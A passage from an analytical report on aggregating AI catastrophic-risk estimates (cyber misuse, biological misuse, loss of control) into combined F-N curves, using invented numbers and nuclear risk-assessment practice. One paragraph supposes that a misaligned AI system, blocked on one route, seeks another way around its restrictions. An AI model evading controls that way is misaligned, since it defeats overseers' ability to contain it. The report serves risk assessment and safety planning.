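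The same report treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, and argues that AI may raise all three factors at once. If, for illustration, AI raised each factor by 50%, the product would be 3.4 times as large, but a team that examined only one factor would report a 50% increase. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) likewise treats AI partly as an amplifier of other catastrophic risks. Such interactions are one reason Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett proposed an integrated assessment of global catastrophic risks instead of separate studies of each.

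A simple model gives events in one band of severity some probability of growing into a higher band. In the invented example, biological events with 1,000 to 99,999 deaths have a frequency of 0.00196 − 0.00046 = 0.0015 a year. Suppose that 5% of them pass 100,000 deaths because a cyberattack disables the response. Then

F(100,000) = 0.00097 + 0.05 × 0.0015 = 0.001045,

a rise of 7.7%. F(1,000) does not change, because these outbreaks already counted there, and F(10 million) does not change if none of them grows that far. So escalation alters the average curve even though it adds no new events.

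Escalation has the greatest effect where a curve is steep. If 5% of cyberattacks with 1,000 to 99,999 deaths escalated in the same way, the cyber frequency at N = 100,000 would rise from 0.00001 to about 0.00006. A cyber team that is sure cyberattacks will stay small is assuming, explicitly or not, that the probability of escalation is very low.

The 5% is invented, but the rest of the example shows roughly what would justify it. Lethal cyberattacks happen 0.02 times a year, so an outbreak that lasts six months has about a 1% chance of coinciding with one. The shared multiplier raises that chance to about 5%, because outbreaks then tend to happen in bad years, when cyberattacks are also frequent. Every one of those overlaps would have to push the outbreak past 100,000 deaths to justify the invented 5%. Otherwise the figure needs another source, such as attackers who wait for an epidemic before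 striking, or cyberattacks that kill nobody directly but slow the response.

Escalation also makes it easy to count deaths twice. If unrelated groups cause the outbreak and the cyberattack, the extra deaths from disease should count only towards the outbreak. If one group plans both, all the deaths belong to one event. Either way, the extra deaths count under biological misuse, although better cyber defences might have prevented them.

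A change of 7.7% is far too small to notice in real estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, when historical data are scarce. Most escalation of the size in the example would leave a scenario in the same band, so an analyst using bands mainly needs to look for links strong enough to move a scenario into the next one. The paper also argues that AI risks spread through connected systems with strong amplification.

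### Attackers who change their plans

Suppose a group of attackers scores each type of attack by multiplying its chance of success by the value the group places on success. With invented numbers, a biological attack scores 10% × 100 = 10 and a cyberattack scores 40% × 20 = 8, so the group chooses the biological attack. A new safeguard then halves the chance that a biological attack succeeds. Its score falls to 5, so the group switches to cyberattacks. An analyst who treated the group's choice as fixed would instead predict half as many successful biological attacks and the same number of cyberattacks.

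Real attackers differ in skill and motive, so they wouldn't all switch together. A standard formula for choices of this kind gives route j a share of

exp(uⱼ) / Σ exp(uₖ),

where u is the attractiveness of a route and the sum covers all the routes, including doing nothing. Making one route harder then moves some attackers to each of the others. Murray and colleagues already use choices within a single attack. A hacker who smuggles data out through a hidden network channel won't also send an insider with a USB stick, so the model lets the attacker take only one of the two. Choices between biology and cyber would need the same treatment one level higher.

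The US government faced this problem when it built something close to a combined profile for terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessed biological, chemical, and radiological and nuclear terrorism separately and then combined the results, according to *National Preparedness* (2011), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. DHS issued integrated assessments in 2008 and 2011, using software that calculates the risk from millions of hypothetical attacks.

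The *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a government working draft, took its estimates of likelihood, deaths, injuries and economic loss for five kinds of attack from the 2011 version. It moved attacks on the food supply out of the chemical and biological categories and into their own category, which kept them from being counted twice. The estimates are secret, so outsiders can't check how they combine.

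In 2008 a National Research Council committee had already severely criticised the first version of the biological part, which covered 28 agents. DHS had asked experts for the probability of each choice a terrorist might make, as an engineer might ask for the probability of a storm. The committee replied that terrorists watch a country's defences and adjust to them, so the probability of a choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It proposed several alternatives, including a model in which the defender invests, the attacker responds to the investments he sees, and the defender then reacts using what those investments provided.

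The committee also objected that DHS published only relative risks, without stating the constant it had divided by. An F-N curve can't be drawn from relative risks alone, because they don't show how often any attack would happen. The committee advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected these and other faults.

According to GAO, by 2011 DHS was estimating the likelihood of an attack partly from intelligence about what an adversary would probably do. That takes account of attackers' preferences, but it isn't the same as working out how they would respond to a new defence. Combining the assessments also didn't ensure that anyone used them. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) found that DHS had used its assessments to directly inform only two of 12 response plans.

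The table shows the invented example with substitution included, on the assumption that attackers who switch routes cause the same distribution of deaths as those already using the new route.

| Invented F(N), events per year | N = 10 | N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new safeguard | 0.02696 | 0.00396 | 0.00097 |
| Half of biological attacks blocked, nobody switches | 0.02448 | 0.00298 | 0.00074 |
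| Half of biological attacks blocked, half of those attackers turn to cyber | 0.02572 | 0.00304 | 0.00074 |
| Half of cyberattacks blocked, nobody switches | 0.01696 | 0.00346 | 0.00097 |
| Half of cyberattacks blocked, a tenth of those attackers turn to biology | 0.01796 | 0.00386 | 0.00106 |

When attackers move from biology to cyber, they undo half of the biology safeguard's benefit for events with at least 10 deaths, but almost none of it for events with at least 100,000, because very few cyberattacks kill that many people. Movement from cyber to biology is more worrying. The cyber safeguard still cuts the frequency of events with at least 10 deaths by a third, but the frequency of events with at least 100,000 deaths rises by 9%. In this example, the frequency of these largest events rises if more than about 0.5% of the blocked cyberattackers switch to biology.

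A tenth is surely too many, since most cybercriminals want money and a hacker who had never handled a pathogen would probably fail. Assuming that newcomers are as deadly as established biological attackers also makes the result look worse. But the threshold is only 0.5%, so an analyst shouldn't dismiss substitution just because most attackers would never switch.

Something similar could happen with loss of control, even though there is no human attacker to redirect. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an AI system can itself discover and exploit failure modes its designers did not know about. If a developer blocks one way for a misaligned system to get around its restrictions, the system may look for another, so the developer can't assume that the risk has fallen by the full frequency of the blocked route.

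### Errors that move together

Errors in the three pathways' estimates can be correlated even if the disasters are independent. If the same experts assess all three pathways and overrate the usefulness of AI, all three estimates will be too high. The same can happen when different experts rely on the same benchmarks.

In the earlier example, each of three pathways has a 60% chance of a true frequency of zero and a 40% chance of 0.01 a year. If the uncertainties are independent, all three frequencies are 0.01 only 6.4% of the time. If they all depend on one unknown fact, such as whether AI gives attackers any real help, all three are 0.01 40% of the time. The mean of the total is 0.012 in both cases, but the range of likely totals is much wider when the uncertainties are dependent. Adding the 95th percentiles of the three pathways usually overstates the 95th percentile of the total, but it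 is exactly right when the errors move together perfectly.

Inside a pathway, shared ignorance can also raise the mean, because there the analyst multiplies uncertain numbers together. Nuclear risk analysts call this state-of-knowledge correlation. Suppose that an attack needs two similar steps, each with the same unknown chance of success q, and the analyst thinks that q is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09. The mean of q is 0.05, and squaring it gives 0.0025 for the chance that both steps succeed. But whichever value is correct applies to both steps, so the right answer is

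(0.01² + 0.09²) / 2 = 0.0041,

which is 64% higher. The general rule comes straight from the definition of variance:

E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q).

Here E is the mean. A variance is never negative, so ignoring the link can make the answer too low but never too high. For two different inputs X and Y, the mean of the product is E[X] × E[Y] plus the covariance of X and Y, which is positive when errors in the two tend to be in the same direction. The correction can be large. If q has a lognormal distribution with a 90% range from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, the mean of q² is about seven times the square of the mean.

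SaferAI's models mostly leave out dependence. Murray and colleagues treat the inputs as independent and give computational reasons for not building a full network in which every factor depends on every other. They acknowledge that the number of attackers should rise when success becomes more likely, and that their models don't measure this. As an invented example, suppose each attacker tries once, and there is an equal chance of 10 attackers with a 5% success rate or 30 with a 15% success rate. Multiplying the average number of attackers (20) by the average success rate (10%) gives 2 successes. The true average is (0.5 + 4.5) / 2 = 2.5, so assuming independence makes the estimate 20% too low.

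SaferAI has a practical reason to leave correlations out. Each one is another number to estimate, and a single model already takes up to a month of part-time work from experts who are hard to find. A badly guessed correlation could also be worse than none. This is reasonable for a model of one kind of ransomware attack, where incident data help keep the inputs realistic. It is harder to defend for a combined profile, because the same uncertainties about AI affect every row.

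The SaferAI method does preserve the link between an expert's estimates for different steps. Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random and takes all its inputs from that person. If that expert is pessimistic about every step, the run uses those estimates together instead of mixing them with a more optimistic expert's. Extending this across pathways would require people who could estimate all three, and few know enough about virology, network intrusion and the control of AI systems to do so.

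A team without such people can sample the shared inputs jointly:

1. List the uncertain quantities that affect more than one pathway, such as how much the best model helps an unskilled user.
2. Draw one value for each of these quantities and use it in every pathway.
3. Draw the remaining inputs separately, given the shared values.
4. Calculate F(N) for each pathway, add the results, and repeat many times.

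Shared ignorance and a common cause are easy to confuse because both can use the same multiplier, M. A common cause that varies from year to year might make one year in ten bad, whereas shared ignorance about a fixed rate might mean a 10% chance that every year is bad. For a single year, the two give identical results. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one event with ten or more deaths in the invented example is 54% if M changes every year but 31% if M is permanent and unknown, because there is then a 90% chance that the rate stays low throughout.

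The two assumptions about M also differ in how much a first disaster should change the forecast. If M is permanent, a year with an event that kills at least 1,000 people raises the chance that M is 7 from 10% to about 70%, and raises the expected rate for the following year about fivefold. If M changes independently every year, the event doesn't change the expected rate for the following year. The National Research Council committee thought that a first terrorist attack would change every assumption and parameter in the DHS assessment, and advised the department to stop modelling repeated attacks. Treating M as permanent lets an analyst calculate part of that change in advance, though not how governments and other attackers would react.

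## Finding which pathway drives the most severe outcomes

The combined profile in the invented example shows 0.00021 events a year with at least 10 million deaths, but it doesn't show what kind of events they are. Swapping the biological and loss-of-control rows would leave the total unchanged at every N, but the worst disasters would then mostly be deliberate biological attacks instead of AI systems acting against instructions. Tighter limits on AI agents would do far more against loss of control than against biological attacks. The analyst therefore has to keep the rows separate and calculate what each one contributes.

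### Shares of events and shares of deaths

The most direct measure is a pathway's share of events,

share of pathway i at N = Fᵢ(N) / F(N),

where Fᵢ is the pathway's own curve and F is the total. Its value at a high N is the pathway's tail share.

A pathway's share of expected deaths takes more work, because it needs a typical death toll for each band of severity. Suppose the typical toll is 100 for events that kill between 10 and 1,000 people, 10,000 and 1 million for the next two bands, and 100 million for everything above 10 million. Cyber misuse then causes an average of

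0.019 × 100 + 0.00099 × 10,000 + 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 21.8 deaths a year.

The same calculation gives about 1,465 deaths a year for biological misuse and 20,305 for loss of control. The total of roughly 21,800 is ten times the average in the earlier simulation, which used the smallest toll in each band.

| Invented example | Share of F(10) | Share of F(1,000) | Share of F(100,000) | Share of F(10 million) | Share of expected deaths |
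|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 74% | 25% | 1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Biological misuse | 18% | 49% | 47% | 5% | 6.7% |
| Loss of control | 7% | 25% | 52% | 95% | 93.2% |

Someone could truthfully report from this table that cyber misuse makes up three-quarters of the risk from AI, or a thousandth of it, so either figure needs to be labelled with what it is a share of. The middle columns matter too. Biological misuse is the largest contributor at N = 1,000 and nearly level with loss of control at N = 100,000, but a reader who saw only the two ends of the curve would think it minor throughout.

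The expected-death share also depends heavily on the typical toll assumed for the top band, which has no natural value because the band runs from 10 million to everyone alive. Lowering the toll from 100 million to 10 million reduces the average to about 2,900 deaths a year and loss of control's share to 80%. With a toll of 8 billion, the average is 1.7 million deaths a year and the share is 95%. In this example, the ranking of the pathways is much less sensitive to the assumed toll than the number of deaths is.

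### Halving or removing a pathway

Someone deciding where to spend money will want to know how far the total would fall if one pathway became safer. In the example, halving the risk from cyber misuse cuts F(10) by 37% and leaves F(10 million) unchanged. Halving the risk from loss of control cuts F(10) by 4% and F(10 million) by 48%. These figures don't include cost, and halving the risk from one pathway could be a hundred times harder than halving the risk from another.

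Nuclear analysts ask the same question about pumps, valves and operators' mistakes. If R is the plant's risk, R₀ is the risk if a component never failed, and R₁ is the risk if it had certainly failed, the two usual measures are

Fussell-Vesely importance = (R − R₀) / R

risk achievement worth = R₁ / R.

The first is the fraction of the risk that would be removed if the component never failed. The second is the factor by which the risk would increase without the component.

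For a pathway, R is F(N) and R₀ is F(N) with that pathway removed. As long as the pathways don't affect one another, the Fussell-Vesely importance equals the share of events, and halving the pathway removes half that share. The two measures come apart when one disaster makes another worse. In the earlier escalation example, cyberattacks pushed 5% of mid-sized biological events past 100,000 deaths, which added 0.000075 to the biological row and raised F(100,000) to 0.001045. Cyber misuse still supplies only 1% of the events at that level. But without any cyberattacks the extra biological events would disappear as well, so its Fussell-Vesely importance is

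(0.00001 + 0.000075) / 0.001045 = 8.1%.

The three pathways' importances now add up to 107% because removing either cyber or biological misuse would prevent the same escalations. An analyst who looked only at shares would undervalue cyber defence by a factor of eight here.

Substitution has the opposite effect, because blocked attackers who switch routes undo part of the reduction. The analyst has to rerun the model with the change in place, because editing one row of a spreadsheet gives the right answer only when the rows don't affect each other.

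Risk achievement worth is hard to apply to a whole pathway, because a frequency has no maximum that corresponds to certain failure. It works well for safeguards and shared conditions. In the earlier example of a common cause, every rate was seven times its average in one year out of ten and a third of its average in the other years. Suppose stolen model weights accounted for the whole difference. If a theft were certain every year, the total would be seven times as high, so preventing theft has a risk achievement worth of 7. If theft never happened, the total would fall to a third, which gives theft a Fussell-Vesely importance of 67% at every N. That is more than any single pathway contributes at N = 1,000 or N = 100,000, even though theft has no row in the profile.

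*Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations*, a 2021 publication from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), notes that a system's risk achievement worth can exceed the sum of its components' worths. Suppose a model's own refusals miss 10% of dangerous requests and a separate monitor independently misses 10%, so 1% get past both. Losing either safeguard would let ten times as many through, but losing both would let through a hundred times as many. Assessing each safeguard separately would therefore greatly understate the pair's importance.

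### Why one pathway takes over in the tail

Which pathway dominates at the far end depends mainly on how steeply each curve falls. Over a range where a curve is straight on logarithmic axes, it has the form

Fᵢ(N) = Aᵢ × (N / N₀)^(−aᵢ),

where Aᵢ is the frequency at some starting number of deaths N₀ and aᵢ is the slope. A slope of 1 means that events with ten times as many deaths are a tenth as frequent. If pathway 1 starts higher but falls more steeply than pathway 2, they cross at

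N* = N₀ × (A₁ / A₂)^(1 / (a₁ − a₂)).

In the invented example, the cyber misuse curve is ten times higher than the loss-of-control curve at N = 10. Its slope up to N = 1,000 is about 0.65, against 0.15 for loss of control, so the curves cross at 10 × 10^(1 / 0.5) = 1,000 deaths. By the same method, biological misuse overtakes cyber misuse at about 220 deaths, and loss of control overtakes biological misuse at about 60,000. Beyond each crossing, the curve with the shallower slope is higher by a ratio that grows with N, as long as the slopes hold.

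Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if very large values remain much more likely than they would be under a bell curve or an exponential curve. A common model for severities above some threshold u is the generalised Pareto distribution, which Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, applies to losses from AI. For an event already above u, the chance that the loss exceeds y is

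(1 + ξ(y − u) / β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape, with a heavy tail when ξ is greater than zero. At large y the curve approaches a straight line with a slope of 1/ξ. For example, suppose two invented pathways both have u = 1,000 deaths, but one has ξ = 0.5 and the other has ξ = 1. Setting β to ξ × u in each makes the lines straight from the start. If the first pathway has 100 times as many events above 1,000 deaths as the second, the two have equal numbers above 100,000, and the second has 100 times as many above 10 million.

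A pathway with a thin-tailed severity distribution becomes negligible at much lower severities. If the deaths from a cyberattack followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 100, the chance of an attack killing more than 10,000 people would be e^(−100), which is effectively zero.

The slope also determines which events contribute most of the expected deaths. With a slope below 1, each tenfold band of severity contributes more expected deaths than the band below it, until the curve reaches some physical limit such as the size of the population. With a slope above 1, small events contribute most. The invented cyber curve has a slope of exactly 1 between N = 1,000 and N = 100,000, and its second and third bands contribute almost equally, at 9.9 and 10 deaths a year.

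It is uncertain whether any of this describes AI. Perrier suggests a mechanism in which an AI system jumps to a harmful state when some parameter, such as its computing resources or the intensity of attacks on it, drifts past a critical value. The argument is theoretical and uses no data. It is also inconsistent, because Perrier assumes that larger losses come from parameters closer to the critical value but then derives a formula in which they come from parameters further away. A more ordinary reason to expect heavy tails is that some harms can multiply after the first mistake, since a pathogen spreads from person to person and an uncontrolled system might copy itself. Many cyberattacks, by contrast, stop doing harm once engineers restore the service.

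Those reasons indicate which curves are likely to be shallow, but they don't give a number for the slope. *Dark Speculation* describes the tail properties of each of its categories of catastrophe, which include energy failures and new pathogens, as unknown. The slope has a large effect when an analyst extends a curve beyond the estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey implies that AI adds about 0.012 biological events a year at N = 100,000. Extending that with a slope of 0.5 gives 0.0012 a year at 10 million deaths, six times the invented figure for loss of control. A slope of 1 gives 0.00012, a little over half the loss-of-control figure. If the biological row used the survey's figure, the leading pathway at 10 million deaths would therefore depend on the slope, which nobody has measured.

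### How far the tail depends on one estimate

Loss of control has the weakest evidence of the three pathways, but it accounts for nearly all of the far tail in the invented example. The table shows how the profile changes when the estimated frequency of loss-of-control events with at least 10 million deaths is divided or multiplied by four. Those events also count at every lower N, so each column changes by the same absolute amount.

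| Invented loss-of-control frequency at 10 million deaths | Total F(10) | Total F(100,000) | Total F(10 million) | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.02681 | 0.00082 | 0.00006 | 6,800 |
| 0.0002 (original) | 0.02696 | 0.00097 | 0.00021 | 21,800 |
| 0.0008 | 0.02756 | 0.00157 | 0.00081 | 81,800 |

At the low-severity end, the total frequency falls by only 0.6% or rises by only 2.2%. At 10 million deaths, it ranges from one event in about 17,000 years to one in 1,200. A factor of four is also a modest allowance for uncertainty, since the range for biological attacks can span a factor of a hundred.

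By contrast, changing every cyber frequency by a factor of four moves F(10) between about 0.012 and 0.087 but changes expected deaths by at most 0.3%. So a developer could spend years improving the cyber estimates and get a much better figure for F(10), yet remain just as uncertain about the worst outcomes.

The finding that loss of control ranks first at 10 million deaths is more secure than the estimate of the total. Loss of control would still rank first unless its frequency there fell below 0.00001, a twentieth of the original estimate. But at 100,000 deaths, biological misuse would rank first if the frequency of loss of control were just 8% lower. A table of shares doesn't show this difference, so the analyst should report how far an estimate would have to move to change the ranking.

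The cyber row has a frequency of zero for events that kill at least 10 million people, so multiplying it by four doesn't test whether that estimate is too low. Suppose someone then thinks of a cyber scenario that would kill 100 million people, perhaps through a long loss of power across several continents, and gives it a frequency of 0.00002 a year, or once in 50,000 years. Adding this scenario raises the total frequency of events that kill at least 10 million people by only a tenth, but it raises the cyber share of expected deaths from 0.1% to 8.5%.

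*Dark Speculation* models mistakes in imagined losses as errors that average out to zero, so they don't change the mean. Errors that could multiply or divide an estimate by the same factor raise the mean, as with the lognormal ranges earlier. For example, if the original 0.0002 is equally likely to be four times too high or four times too low, the possible values are 0.00005 and 0.0008. Their mean is 0.000425, about twice the original.

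### What happened when nuclear analysts added unequal estimates

Fuel in a reactor can overheat after a pump fails, a fire burns through control cables, or an earthquake strikes. Analysts estimate the yearly frequency of damage to the reactor core from each cause and add the estimates. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) call this addition mathematically correct in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, a report on probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They are concerned about the quality of the estimates being added.

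Analysts usually model internal faults first and in the most detail, while fire models can be cruder. To avoid tracing every cable through a plant, a fire analyst may assume that some backup systems fail, even though they could still have prevented an accident. The model may also leave out the effect of putting out the fire. These shortcuts tend to make fire look more dangerous than it is. Drouin and colleagues warn that such caution can mask the real contributors to the risk or push the total over a limit. According to the IAEA, when an over-cautious estimate dominates the total, the rows with more realistic estimates look less important than they are.

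The same could easily happen with AI. Suppose the loss-of-control team in the invented example had deliberately chosen high values, making every value in its row ten times too high. With that row corrected, biological misuse would account for 88% of events with at least 100,000 deaths instead of 47%, and halving it would reduce the frequency of such events by 44% instead of 24%. The team's intended safety margin would have made biosecurity look about half as useful as it was.

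Crude analysis can also hide a risk. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 used simplified methods for fires and external events such as earthquakes, and mostly concluded that they mattered little. According to the IAEA, later studies found that the contribution of external events might not be so low and varied from site to site. Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, studied a site with two reactors and two connected spent fuel pools, and found that earthquakes account for more than half the frequency of accidents that damage both reactors while they are running. An analyst who had dismissed earthquakes as minor would have missed the main cause of some of the worst accidents at the site.

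Their study also gives a real example of a total whose composition changes. In one group of accident scenarios, the fuel pools account for 72% of the combined radiation dose to people within 50 miles. In another group, which differs only in how long ago a reactor shut down for refuelling, they account for 39%. Cooper and colleagues advise caution in comparing their figures for multi-reactor accidents with those for single-reactor accidents, because the multi-reactor figures leave out some causes that the single-reactor figures include.

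Importance measures don't transfer well either. Drouin and colleagues say that analysts can't simply add measures from separate hazard models. If a safeguard halves biological misuse and cuts cyber misuse by a tenth, adding the two reductions gives a meaningless 60%. Weighting each reduction by the pathway's share of events gives a fall of 17% in F(10) and 24% in F(100,000). These figures depend on the accuracy of those shares, so an over-cautious estimate in one row would distort them as well.

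The total can look more certain than it is when one team supplies a range and another a single number. The IAEA points out that adding a single number to a range shifts the range without widening it. If the biosecurity team gave a range at 10 million deaths and the loss-of-control team gave only its estimate of 0.0002, the uncertainty band around the total would be too narrow, because it would reflect doubt about only 5% of the events and leave out doubt about the other 95%, for which the evidence is weakest.

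The IAEA doesn't conclude that every part needs equally detailed analysis. Refining a cautious estimate for a hazard would waste effort if the estimate is already far too small to matter. Both publications instead advise showing decision-makers how the estimates differ in realism, and Drouin and colleagues recommend giving them the results for every relevant contributor as well as the total.

### Whether to publish a total at all

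A critic could accept all of this advice and still object to the total line. Cyber misuse is the only pathway with many recorded incidents, and even those records mostly concern financial losses. In the invented example, its share of events falls below half at about 100 deaths. Beyond that point, most of the total comes from pathways whose evidence is largely opinion, and by 10 million deaths all of it does. Because the total is one continuous line, a reader who trusts the left-hand end may trust the right-hand end too. Without the total, a reader would at least see that the far tail was mainly one group's judgement about loss of control.

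People will still combine the risks even if the curves are kept separate. A government with one budget for AI safety has to divide it among biosecurity, cyber defence and research on control, and the division implies a view of how the risks compare. If the analyst won't make the comparison, officials will make it in their heads, probably with different assumptions about severity and no correction for double counting. Their assumptions would be much harder to challenge than published numbers.

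Nuclear analysts faced a similar objection, since their models never covered everything. The Electric Power Research Institute, the American electricity industry's research body, says in a presentation on nuclear risk models that completeness is "an issue to address, not an impediment to move forward" (EPRI (2026)). That view suits an industry that could start with a detailed model of internal faults and add other hazards to it, but it is less reassuring for AI, where the pathway with the best data may contribute almost nothing to the worst outcomes.

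It seems better to publish the total, because people will make the comparison anyway and the sensitivity tests require it. But the critic is right about how the line looks. At 10 million deaths, the invented total is almost entirely the loss-of-control estimate, and the graph should make that obvious.

### Drawing the curve

The main graph should show a thick line for the total and a thinner line for each pathway, all on the same logarithmic axes. Readers can then see where the pathways cross and which one the total follows. The total line should be solid where most of the total is based on recorded incidents and dashed elsewhere. In the invented example, if the cyber estimates were based on records of deaths, the line would change from solid to dashed at about N = 100.

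Stacked bands of colour don't work on a logarithmic axis, because a band's height depends on its position in the stack as well as its size. If the vertical axis starts at 0.00001 events a year and loss of control is the lowest band, that band fills two-thirds of the stack's height at N = 10, although it supplies only 7% of the events. With cyber misuse at the bottom instead, that band would fill 96%. The shares belong in a second, smaller graph underneath, with the same horizontal axis and a linear vertical scale from 0% to 100%. The bands can be stacked accurately there, and a reader can look straight down from any point on the total to see what it consists of.

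The uncertainty band should include the uncertainty from every pathway, so any team that supplied a single number needs to provide a range. Plotting the total twice more, once with the weakest estimate multiplied by four and once with it divided by four, would show how much of the band comes from that estimate.

Each pathway also needs a grade for its evidence. At an NRC workshop on fires, earthquakes, shutdowns and the later stages of accidents, specialists sorted the sources of uncertainty by type and subjectively ranked each as high, medium or low. An AI profile could use the same grades, but it should assign them by range of severity as well as by pathway. For example, uncertainty might be medium for cyberattacks that kill ten people but is surely high for those that kill 100,000.

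A short table beside the graphs can show the frequency and each pathway's share at a few values of N, the expected-death shares, and the death toll assumed for the top band. It should also list the scenarios that contribute most at the highest N and include the rule for assigning mixed scenarios to pathways. For the invented example, the table would also show that loss of control would no longer be the largest contributor at N = 100,000 if its estimate fell by 8%.

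## Comparing the combined profile with a limit

On an F-N plot, the limit on acceptable total risk is usually a criterion line, and a combined profile that rises above the line at any point fails. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* describes such a line by its height at one death and its slope on logarithmic axes. With a slope of 1, the limit at 1,000 deaths is a hundredth of the limit at 10.

A limit can also apply at a single number of deaths. In the invented example, suppose society will accept at most 0.003 events a year that kill 1,000 people or more.

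| Invented example at N = 1,000 | Events per year | Against the whole limit (0.003) | Against an equal share (0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 0.001 | Passes | Just passes |
| Biological misuse | 0.00196 | Passes | Fails |
| Loss of control | 0.001 | Passes | Just passes |
| **Total** | **0.00396** | **Fails** | |

All three teams could truthfully report that their pathway meets the limit, but the total is 32% above it. The limit applies to AI as a whole, and each team has compared only its own pathway with it. Three pathways each just under 0.003 would all pass this test, even though their combined risk would be almost three times the limit.

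The 0.003 limit is invented to make the arithmetic easy and isn't a suggestion. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite a survey of industries and countries in which the accepted frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion a year. Even the loosest of these is 3,000 times stricter than the invented limit. Some of that gap is reasonable, because many such limits cover only one plant or activity.

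Checking the total at a single number of deaths also leaves the rest of the curve untested. If the invented limit were extended into a line with a slope of 1, it would allow 0.3 events a year at N = 10, and the total would pass easily. The total would be 32 times the limit at N = 100,000 and 700 times the limit at N = 10 million. With a slope of 0.5, it would be only seven times the limit at N = 10 million. The choice of slope therefore matters far more in the tail than the 32% excess at N = 1,000.

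### Dividing a limit among pathways

If the limit applies to the total, each team needs to know how much of the limit its pathway may use. Koessler and colleagues say that, as a general rule, a limit should be stricter the fewer scenarios it covers, because those scenarios are a smaller part of the overall risk. Their example is US rocket launches, which used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. A single limit of 100 in a million for all three together replaced them to simplify licensing. That is close to the sum of the old limits, 90 in a million.

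The old and new rules can still give different results for the same launch. A launch with a debris risk of 40 in a million, or even 95 in a million, would have failed under the old rules but passes under the new ones if the other two dangers add almost nothing. A combined limit lets the operator choose where to reduce the risk, which is usually cheaper, but it also allows nearly all of the permitted risk to come from one danger.

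In the invented example, equal shares of the limit would require a 49% reduction in biological misuse risk and no change in the other two pathways. Shares proportional to current risk would require a 24% reduction in all three. A third option is to reduce risk wherever doing so costs least. All three options bring the total down to 0.003, but they differ in who bears the cost.

If each category gets an equal share of the limit, the result depends on how many categories the analyst uses. Suppose the biosecurity team splits its row into viruses and bacteria, with 0.00098 events a year each. If the share stays at 0.001, both now pass, even though the total is unchanged. If the regulator instead divides the limit into four shares of 0.00075, all four categories fail.

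If every pathway stays within its share, and the shares add up to no more than the limit, the listed risks together meet the limit. The total can also meet the limit when one pathway exceeds its share. With a limit of 0.004, for example, the invented total would pass even though biological misuse would exceed an equal share of 0.00133. It therefore seems better to test the total against the limit and use the shares to assign work. The shares should also vary with the number of deaths. The cyber row is zero at 10 million deaths, so a third of the limit would be wasted on it there. Some of the limit should also be kept in reserve for scenarios that nobody has listed.

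An engineer testing a model can do little with a share expressed in events per year. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions, because risk estimates are still unreliable. For biological misuse, the company would ask how capable a model could become, with a given set of safeguards, before the estimated frequency exceeded the pathway's share.

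### Dividing a limit among developers

The risks from different developers overlap more than the risks from different pathways do. Take the earlier case of three companies whose models could each help the same attackers, and suppose the attacks happen 0.0003 times a year. If we attribute all the attacks to every company, they count as 0.0009 a year against the limit. If we attribute to each company only the attacks that its own model adds, the total is zero.

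The Shapley value, from game theory, is a compromise. The analyst imagines adding the models one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds. Here, whichever model comes first adds 0.0003 and the others add nothing. Each model comes first in a third of the orders, so each company's charge is 0.0001 and the three charges add up to 0.0003. However, only someone who can see all three companies' estimates can calculate these charges. Adding a fourth company with an equally capable model would also cut each charge to 0.000075, even though the first three companies had done nothing to make their models safer.

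Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies can count their competitors' expected models as part of the baseline risk, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Giving every company an equal share of the limit would avoid this, but a developer with few users would get as much room as the largest. Shares based on use would favour companies that are already big. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw every copy later, so it may never be able to give back the part of the limit that the model uses.

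AI companies currently make most of these choices. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) point out that society accepts the combined risk from all AI companies, while most discussion is about each company's own procedures, and that it is hard to work out how much of the risk each system contributes. They describe the question of who sets the acceptable level as a political one that governments have so far left to developers. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set it.

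There is also a practical argument for a public body. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, but governments hold the intelligence about who might attack and with what resources. In Europe, the AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, will receive risk reports from every company that signs the Code of Practice, so it is better placed than any single developer to add up the risks. It would also have to check the reports, because a company gains room under a shared limit by underestimating its own risk, and the evidence is so weak that a company could do this without saying anything clearly false.

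### Alternatives to adding

Many assessments produce ratings such as "high" or "level 4", which, unlike frequencies, can't be added. The simplest way to combine ratings is to take the worst one. Wisakanto and colleagues do this in the workbook for their risk assessment framework, which gives each scenario a risk level from 0 to 9 based on its severity and likelihood. A report card shows the highest level overall as the "total maximum risk level". They take the maximum within each group of scenarios so that averaging doesn't dilute the worst risks. That is a good reason not to average, but adding frequencies wouldn't dilute the worst risks either.

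Taking the maximum is misleading when there are many moderate risks, because fifty scenarios at level 6 give the same result as one. In the invented example, the highest pathway has 0.00196 events a year at N = 1,000, which is within the limit, but the total exceeds it. An assessor can also lower the result by dividing the same danger into narrower scenarios. The workbook's likelihood bands are mostly a factor of ten wide, so splitting one scenario into ten equally likely parts moves each part down a band.

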